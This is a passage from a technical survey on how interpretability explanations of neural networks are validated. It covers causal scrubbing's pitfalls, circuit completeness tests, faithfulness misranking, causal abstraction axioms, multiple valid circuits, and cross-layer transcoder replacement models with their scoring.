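The parenthesis study also shows that an incorrect description may lower the score only slightly. The researchers began with a simplified hypothesis, that the two counting heads check only for equal numbers of each kind of parenthesis, although their earlier work had suggested that these heads check the first parenthesis too. This version recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the requirement that the string start with an open parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but the researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The two conditions usually agree in the test data, so swaps based on the wrong one rarely harm the model's performance. If two features were perfectly correlated, the test could not distinguish them.

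A control experiment shows the same thing. According to the explanation, the counting heads rely on a first-layer head that measures the proportion of open parentheses. When the researchers replaced that head's contribution on these routes with its output on a random string, the score fell from 88% to 84%. They considered the difference significant, but only four percentage points separated their account from one in which the first-layer head plays no part in these routes.

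Mistakes in an explanation can also cancel out, even on a single input. For example, a useful shortcut might add 10 to the score of the correct answer, while another mechanism adds 3 and an inhibitory circuit subtracts 3. The inhibitory circuit exists because the shortcut is misleading on other inputs, but the test data includes only inputs where the shortcut works. An explanation that includes only the shortcut gives 10, the same as the full network, so it appears complete even though it omits two mechanisms. Comparing outputs one input at a time would not reveal the omission. The discussion of Redwood Research's appendix gives a simpler example, a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), which an explanation with one sine term matches on every input.

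Swapping can improve performance by reducing noise. Suppose a network's output contains two error terms that are always equal, each with a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the explanation treats them as unrelated, the test draws them from different inputs and the variance of the sum falls to 2. Something similar happened with the parenthesis checker. A basic account of the nesting head's inputs scored 77%, and the score rose to 84% when the researchers split the information at each position into several parts and sampled them separately. This made the hypothesis more specific but did not correct it, and they concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

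The swaps can leak the right answer. Redwood Research describes a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled value that the model can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also answer "I don't know" for no points. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round.

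Suppose a researcher claims that the model's output in hard rounds represents the correct bit. To test this, the algorithm replaces each hard input with one that has the same value under the hypothesis. Half the time it picks an easy input on which the model happens to guess that bit, so the scrubbed model gets half the hard rounds right. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, even after some losses in the easy rounds. The extra accuracy comes from the interpretation graph, which must compute the hash to choose the swaps. An improvement that large would look suspicious by itself, but a smaller one could hide damage caused by other errors.

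Finally, a researcher can get a perfect score by claiming very little. If the hypothesis says that every detail of every part of the model matters, no swaps are allowed and the scrubbed model is the same as the original. Treating the entire parenthesis checker as one step that decides whether the string is balanced also recovers 100%. A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that sorts lists with the mergesort algorithm. The hypothesis that it uses quicksort instead would fail if the interpretation graph set out the steps of quicksort, but the test could not distinguish the two algorithms if the graph had a single step called "sort".

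A very specific claim can also go untested. If it allows swaps only between texts with a rare combination of names in particular positions, the dataset may contain just one such text, leaving nothing to swap it with.

The test still has some value despite these failures. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* applied it to artificial networks whose workings were known in advance. The test accepted the true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but some false hypotheses also passed.

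### Proposed repairs

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. Its main proposal is to add an adversary, a person or program that tries to change the score by making the hypothesis more specific. Each swap must then fit both the original hypothesis and the adversary's additions. In the shortcut example, the adversary could add the inhibitory circuit, which would reduce the total from 10 to 7, showing that something else was contributing 3. For the parenthesis checker, the adversary could insist on sampling all the information at each position together, and the score would fall from 84% back to 77%.

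This needs a way to combine any two hypotheses, which Redwood did not have. The adversary may divide the network into parts that don't match the original researcher's. The Alignment Research Center, a research group whose ideas inspired much of the proposal, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

An adversary doesn't help against the claim that everything matters, because that claim leaves the adversary nothing to add. The suggested remedy is to penalise size. Redwood tentatively proposed limiting how far a hypothesis can reduce the randomness of the swaps, which the claim that everything matters would reduce the most. Members of the team also described experiments that combined an adversary with a size penalty. They used gradient descent to search for explanations, penalised those that relied on more dimensions of the residual stream, and required that an adversary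 could not change the scrubbed model's predictions much by restoring parts the explanation had excluded. They presented this as work in progress.

Later researchers have adopted the preference for small explanations more readily than they have adopted the adversary. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection whenever the smaller circuit does not score much worse by causal scrubbing's standard. To limit computation, ACDC tests which connections matter but not what information they carry, so it drops the feature that made causal scrubbing stricter than an ordinary circuit test. Its circuits are smaller, but the missing mechanisms in the shortcut example could still cancel out.

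The full method has had limited use. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which soon moved away from interpretability, later wrote that there had been little follow-up, partly because the method is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that people had used it with reasonable success on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check circuits.

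Causal scrubbing's standard remains hard to meet, even in networks trained to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models in which most weights are zero and reports that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early tests, satisfying even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than satisfying mean ablation. The researchers used mean ablation instead and left full causal scrubbing to future work.

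## When is a circuit complete as well as faithful?

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either one works. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why a circuit needs to be more than faithful. A researcher who finds C1 and ablates everything else gets the model's full performance, so C1 is perfectly faithful. But C1 is an incomplete explanation, because the intact model also runs C2.

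Their remedy is a test of completeness under knockouts, which compares the circuit with the model after damaging both in the same way. Call the circuit C, the model M and the score F. On the Mary-and-John task, F is the average gap between the logits of the two names. The researcher picks a set K of components from the circuit, knocks them out of both the circuit and the model, and calculates

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

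The circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. When K is empty, the score is the ordinary measure of faithfulness.

As a small case, let C1 consist of heads a and b in series, and C2 of heads c and d. The model scores 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. If the explanation names only C1, the results are as follows:

| Heads knocked out (K) | C1 without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
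|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| a and b | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An explanation that names all four heads scores 0 for each of its 16 subsets. Any explanation that included the whole model would also score 0 for every subset, so Wang and colleagues also require minimality. For each component, there must be some set of knockouts after which removing that component makes a real difference. Head a looks useless while C2 is intact, but once c and d are removed, removing a lowers the score from 4 to 0.

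### Searching for the subset that reveals a gap

A circuit with *n* components has 2ⁿ subsets. For 26 heads that is about 67 million, and testing each one means running two altered networks on many sentences. A random sample can easily miss a subset that reveals a difference between the circuit and the model. In an extreme case, three of the 26 heads are interchangeable copies, the other 23 are each indispensable, and the model has a fourth copy that the researcher overlooked. Removing a subset K that includes any of the 23 makes both the circuit and the model fail. Otherwise, both succeed as long as at least one of the three copies remains. They differ only when K is exactly those three copies, which is one subset in 67 million.

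Wang and colleagues therefore knocked out three kinds of subset: ten drawn at random, whole classes of heads that do the same job, and ten built by a greedy search that changed the subset one component at a time to widen the gap between the circuit's score and the model's. With nothing knocked out, the circuit's score is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. The random and class knockouts produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09. The subsets that produced these large gaps usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers left the explanation to future work.

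A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, scored within 0.1 of the model. By that measure it was more faithful than the full circuit. It was less complete under random and class knockouts, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

Passing for every K would show completeness only on the sentences used in the test. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had predicted such errors because, by their account, the circuit relies on detecting repeated names. But some heads also attended to the new mention, and the analysis did not cover the effects of that.

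Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a test from earlier work that requires less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. This takes only one knockout, the case where K is the entire circuit. The test detects the missing twin in the small example, because the model still scores 4 without C1. It would not detect the fourth copy in the 26-head example. Removing the circuit also removes 23 indispensable heads, so the model fails whether or not the researcher missed a spare.

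Chen, Yang and colleagues also explain why automated searches tend to leave out redundant parts. Most searches start with the intact model, corrupt connections, and keep those whose corruption changes the output. When two paths feed an OR gate, corrupting either one alone doesn't change the output. A search that removes connections one at a time will discard one path and then keep the other, because corrupting the remaining path does change the output. A search that estimates every connection's effect separately may discard both. Preferring small circuits makes these omissions more likely, because the smallest faithful circuit needs only one path into each OR gate.

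If the researcher instead starts with a corrupted run and restores connections, the search finds both paths into the OR, because restoring either one is enough to recover the answer. This approach has trouble with an AND, where restoring only one of two necessary inputs does not recover the answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both searches. Connections that matter only when corrupted belong to an AND, those that matter only when restored belong to an OR, and those that matter in both cases contribute to a sum.

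### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search that finds a better circuit also needs a way to identify it as better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores can do this. They compared circuits of equal size, so that none had an advantage from keeping more of the model.

Each circuit received a faithfulness score based on the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the intact model's on 100 prompts. A second score, from another 100 prompts, measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for the year-comparison task, how often its answer was numerically valid. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score had the worse second score.

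The candidates came from four automated search methods, applied to four tasks with circuits that earlier researchers had described. With resampling ablation in both measurements, the results were:

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of agreement in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 percentage points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 percentage points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 percentage points |
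| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 percentage points |

The losses are small, and with 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of these reversals may be sampling noise. The choice of ablation can make the problem much worse. When Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness with zero ablation and kept the second measurement unchanged, 42.9% of the Edge-SP pairs were misranked, with an average loss of 11.75 points.

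The problem does not depend on the search methods either. Geng and colleagues also made candidates by swapping some components of published circuits for others, and faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of those pairs under resampling. Misranking also occurred in small models built to contain known mechanisms.

They attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates those unusual inputs rather than because it does what the intact model does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some such restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness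 score, both on new prompts and on those used to find the restoration. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence about how often distortion causes misranking, because the researchers selected the pairs and tried up to 50 restorations for each. How much we can conclude from the figure of 96 also depends on how easily the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

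Judging circuits by their behaviour has limits too. Geng and colleagues measure agreement with everything outside the circuit resampled, so their test is itself an ablation test, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Agreement and KL divergence can also differ simply because a tiny change in probabilities may flip a close answer. On one task, completing Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time, and several search methods found circuits that did better. "Worse" in this study therefore means worse at reproducing the model's answers, which may not be the same as further from the true mechanism.

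Context distortion also complicates the knockout test. The model without K still has most of its normal signals, while the circuit without K has almost none. A large gap between them may come from a missing component or from the unnatural conditions in which the circuit runs.

### Checking the steps in between

The tests so far compare final outputs. A stronger requirement is that the explanation's steps match what happens inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* defines this match by treating the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models. Intervening on a step of the algorithm must have the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

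An interchange intervention gives some of a network's neurons the values they have on a different input. For example, suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results, and the researcher matches each check to a group of neurons. Given two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, the answer is "false". The researcher then gives the neurons for the second check the values they have on an input whose second pair does match. If the explanation is right, the network's answer changes to "true". Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention can also test whether the answer changes when the explanation implies that it should.

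Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Like loss recovered, this score needs a baseline. Suppose each position is equally likely to hold any of three shapes, and the researcher picks neurons that have no effect on the answer. Swapping them never changes the network's answer. The algorithm's answer also stays the same in 5/9 of cases, because the second pairs of two random inputs give the same result that often. The score would therefore be 56% even though the choice of neurons was completely wrong.

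Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this accuracy compares only outputs, even though the underlying theory is about internal steps. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and require two translations at each one, from the network's activations into the explanation's symbols and back again. An explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms, on all but a small share of inputs:

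- **Prefix equivalence:** running the explanation from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that step.
- **Component equivalence:** each single step gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's answer stays the same when the explanation replaces everything up to a given step.
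- **Component replaceability:** the answer stays the same when the explanation replaces one step alone.

Testing single steps is not enough because small errors can build up along the chain, as they seemed to in the parenthesis checker.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a logical formula with ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and the model decides whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all ten. It is right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first block parses the formula into clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons test the formula against different assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

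They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler version gives each neuron a list of assignments and says that it is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complicated version uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. These are upper estimates of the error rates, at 95% confidence:

| What goes wrong | Simple lists | Decision trees |
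|---|---|---|
| The explanation's clauses differ from the first block's | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Replacing the first block changes the answer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The predicted states of the 34 neurons differ from the real ones | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing everything up to those neurons changes the answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple lists are much worse at predicting the neurons but better at reproducing the model's answers. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore choose the description that predicts the network's internal state less accurately. The mismatch rate is higher than the error rate for individual neurons, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a mismatch. If the errors were independent, a mismatch rate of 18.2% would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron.

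The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues treat "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₁" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the order hardly affects the second block. If order counted, the clause error would rise from almost zero to 84.9%. When translating symbols back into activations, they had to set active neurons well above the activation threshold. Without this boost, replacement changed the answer on 13.5% of inputs for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

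Palumbo and colleagues found something similar with an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated internal states with the same downstream effects as equal, but one step failed on every input when they only rounded the values to one decimal place. Ignoring differences that have no effect is sensible, but it leaves less for the equivalence axioms to check. They say the four axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient.

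### Several explanations for the same evidence

Stricter tests would support a claim of completeness better if only one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this was so in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

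A single network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 assignments of logic gates to neurons that fitted the activations, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network also gave more than one explanation. Both algorithms tested achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements.

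Some of these explanations may be close variants, such as circuits that differ by one connection. But the number grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 circuit-based explanations for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show why.

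There is some evidence that a circuit can pass the removal test for completeness and still leave out most of another circuit that does the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the Mary-and-John task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, so each left out more than 90% of the other. Both preferred the right name on every test sentence. When the researchers removed either circuit and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, so both circuits count as complete by this test.

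Chen, Jin and colleagues think the intact model supports the task through several mechanisms at once, which share few connections and are partly redundant. They distinguish these from the backup heads, which take over only after damage. When they extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking and the combined set kept growing. One circuit had three connections, and none was indispensable, since the search found other good circuits after any one of them was removed.

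The search may instead have assembled routes that work in isolation but contribute little in the intact model, because it optimises over roughly 32,500 connections for a subset that performs the task. The test is also lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above another. The experiment clearly shows that more than one circuit can meet these criteria, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses all the circuits found.

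The circuit found for a task also depends on the prompts, the training and the level of detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes findings that different sentence templates for the Mary-and-John task produce systematically different circuits, and that small changes in training can lead networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. Two tasks can therefore appear to share a mechanism when they use different neurons inside the same components.

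A claim of completeness depends on why several explanations fit. If the model runs several circuits at once, a complete account has to include all of them. If some of the circuits are artifacts of the search, a circuit's passing the test is weak evidence that the model normally uses it.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison works because the two formulations agree in every case. The XOR circuits do too, which can be confirmed by checking all four combinations of inputs, but nobody can check every prompt for two circuits in a language model.

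## How much of a language model do replacement models reproduce?

A circuit usually covers a single task. A component trained to imitate part of a model can replace that part on any text, so researchers can test it on ordinary prose instead of sentences written for one task. They can also replace much more of the model at once, but each replacement adds its own errors.

### From one layer to all of them

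The smallest change is to insert one sparse autoencoder. The model runs normally up to some layer, and the later layers continue from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation there. Any rise in loss therefore comes from a single reconstruction error. OpenAI inserted an autoencoder into GPT-4 and reported the rise in loss as the cut in training compute that would have the same effect. The autoencoder only approximates a vector that the original layers have already computed, so it doesn't replace any of the model's computation.

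A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, so it takes over some of the model's computation. Training one for each MLP layer gives a set of per-layer transcoders that can replace all the MLPs together.

The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used goes a step further by giving each feature a separate output direction for its own layer's MLP and each later one. The imitation of the fifth MLP's output, for example, adds up contributions from five layers of features:

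ŷ₅ = W₁→₅ a₁ + W₂→₅ a₂ + W₃→₅ a₃ + W₄→₅ a₄ + W₅→₅ a₅

Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and W₁→₅ holds their output directions for layer 5. Training minimises the squared difference between each ŷ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. For an 18-layer model, the extra output directions mean about nine times as many decoder parameters as in per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

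Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features at layer 1. The result is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the replacement has a different causal structure.

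Errors compound when all the MLPs are replaced at once. The transcoder is trained only on activations from the original model, but in the full replacement only the first set of features still receives such inputs. Later features receive a residual stream that already contains the earlier errors. The attention layers receive the same altered stream, so they may move different information.

Suppose that replacing any one layer left the model's most likely token unchanged 96% of the time, independently of the other layers. Replacing 17 layers would then leave the token unchanged only 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50% of the time, and replacing 36 would leave it unchanged 23% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and one may undo another, but the calculation shows why a good score for a single layer doesn't imply a good score for the whole model.

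### The 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs, because its first layer lacks one. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for it has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. This replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

The test used only prompts for which the original model's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%. A match is therefore also a correct answer, and replacing the MLPs cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. The match rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower. Easy tokens would raise it, while tokens that the original gets wrong might lower it, because the top candidates often have similar probabilities.

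The transcoder reconstructs activations much better than it reproduces answers, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% averaged over layers. The error can be this low even when the replacement model fails to reproduce half of the original model's answers, because the reconstruction test gives each layer the original model's activations, so errors don't compound from layer to layer.

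For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models, but Haiku was reconstructed less accurately than the 18-layer model even with three times as many features. Training transcoders also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a transcoder with 2 million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

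Other groups have reached similar levels of agreement on small models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 79 active features per token. The 59% and the 50% come from different models and perhaps different kinds of test token, so comparing them doesn't show which replacement is better.

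### What attention still does

Even the 50% figure overstates how much of the model the features explain, because the replacement still uses the original attention layers, whose computation it doesn't explain.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which their method leaves out the whole mechanism. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head leads the model to predict "Sally". The method shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output, not how the model picked that word out of all the others.

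The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The explanation traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B, but leaves out the step in which the model recognises 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found features that mark correct answers and showed by intervention that these features matter, but they could only guess at how attention uses them. They describe their explanations as "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

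### Adding the errors back

A replacement that gets half the answers wrong is an awkward tool for studying a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version for each prompt, which they call the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the reconstruction error at every layer and token. Then they add each error back to the transcoder's output:

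ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same construction with ordinary transcoders.

The local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because its error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match exactly, since the error terms would supply everything the MLPs had done. The errors are also recorded for one prompt, so the match need not hold on another. Ameisen and colleagues separately test whether the two models respond alike to changes in their activations by perturbing features.

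The local version makes the interactions between features easy to calculate. With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its strength multiplied by a constant. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Each layer and token has one error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error node can't trace it any further.

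### Scoring the graph

The local replacement always matches the original model, so a useful score has to measure how much of the match depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Both scores first take the absolute value of each effect on a node and divide it by the sum of those absolute values, so that every node's inputs add up to 100%.

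The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. It is calculated by multiplying the shares of input along each such path and adding up the products. The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

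A graph with four nodes is enough to calculate both. It has one prompt token, one error node, one feature and one output:

| Connection | Effect | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token to feature | +3 | 75% |
| Error to feature | +1 | 25% |
| Feature to output | +6 | 60% |
| Token to output | +2 | 20% |
| Error to output | −2 | 20% |

The token reaches the output directly and through the feature:

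replacement score = 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65

The other 0.35 starts at the error node. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and 80% of its input is explained. The feature has a weight of 0.60, its influence on the output, and 75% of its input is explained:

graph completeness score = (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 0.78

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because it counts any path that starts at an error as unexplained, however many features come afterwards. The gap tends to widen as paths get longer. If every node on a long chain gets 80% of its input from explained sources, the completeness score stays at 0.80, while the replacement score falls by a fifth with every step.

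Ameisen and colleagues list these scores for an example in which the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". They appear to describe that single graph and not an average over prompts:

| Replacement | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the cross-layer transcoder probably has the higher replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter and lose influence at fewer steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Keeping 0.80 of the influence at each of 2.3 steps leaves 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, while keeping 0.78 at each of 3.7 steps leaves 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These figures support the explanation only roughly, because the path lengths come from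 a different prompt.

Neither score measures how easy a graph is to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph made from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, because nothing is missing from it. Such a graph would be far too large to read. Comparing replacements fairly therefore requires them to have a similar number of active units per token.

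The scores also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph for "Aunt Sally" could score well without explaining why the model attended to "Sally". Because the graph contains only active features, it also omits any feature that mattered because it was suppressed. In Haiku, features for known people and places switch off features for "can't answer". A graph for a wrong answer wouldn't show that the "can't answer" features should have been active, and this omission wouldn't lower its scores.

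### What pruning costs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count anything they remove as error. In the four-node graph, the feature supplies 60% of the output's input. Removing the feature would turn that 60% into error, and both scores would fall to 0.20.

In practice, researchers remove the least influential nodes first. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a prompt in which the model finishes an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". The threshold is roughly the share of total influence that the remaining nodes have to account for:

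| Threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study a graph pruned to 27 nodes in an afternoon, but more than 40% of the input to its important nodes would be unexplained. Across prompts, the default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lower completeness by about 20%.

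The diagrams in published case studies are simpler than the full graphs. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They chose not to score these diagrams, so the scores apply only to the full graphs and not to the explanation that most readers see.

Pruning can still be better than training a transcoder to use very few features. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these two ways of getting a small graph and recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. They also report that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every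 node on the scrambled words was an error node.

### Open-weight transcoders

Several groups have since released transcoders for open-weight models. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B that cross-layer transcoders generally get higher replacement scores than per-layer ones. On GPT-2, this held even when both had the same number of parameters.

Zhuo and colleagues provide a direct comparison on a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They trained four cross-layer transcoders of the same size that differ in how they choose which features are active. JumpReLU, the method Anthropic used, gives each feature a threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in every layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest in the whole model. Cross-Layer BatchTopK chooses across a batch of text during training and switches to thresholds afterwards.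 All four faced the same 100 prompts:

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The unexplained variance also differs between layers. With ten features in every layer, it was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The best method lowered it in those middle layers by less than two percentage points.

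The choice of prompts probably favours all four methods. Like Ameisen and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence. They also required that the token had not appeared earlier in the prompt, which rules out copying of the "Aunt Sally" kind, where the prediction depends mostly on attention. When training the transcoders and measuring the variance, they discarded extremely large activations, nearly all of which came from the first token of a text.

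Comparing their completeness score of 0.902 and replacement score of 0.617 with Anthropic's 0.80 and 0.61 doesn't support any trend, because Anthropic's scores appear to come from one prompt in a different model.

### When the measures disagree

Within a single study, one measure can improve while another gets worse. Lindsey and colleagues took per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and trained them further, together in the model, to bring the full replacement's output closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20. If this is in nats and measured from the original's predictions, the replacement went from giving tokens about 72% of the probability the original gave them to about 82%, on a geometric average weighted by the original's predictions. Unexplained variance stayed near 23%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the replacement's graphs depended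 slightly more on error nodes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero, instead of training new features. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the resulting error was larger than the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. They then trained a single linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the full replacement had a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was still much higher. The pattern held across several model families.

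Part of this advantage may come from the training, which directly rewarded low KL divergence. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment shows that transcoders also improve on that measure when trained for it. Still, the result is evidence against using reconstruction error to measure how much of the model's behaviour is missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's output.

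They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Such copies accounted for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through the models they examined. Much of the replacement model, which is meant to be more interpretable, therefore closely copies the original model's neurons. However, transcoders were much better than neurons at picking out particular two-word phrases, and Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at the usual numbers of active features.

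### Attention, weights and sparse training

Replacing the MLPs more accurately would still leave attention unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues suggested training replacement layers for attention too. Lindsey and colleagues mention a later extension of attribution graphs to attention, but at the time nobody had reproduced it on open models.

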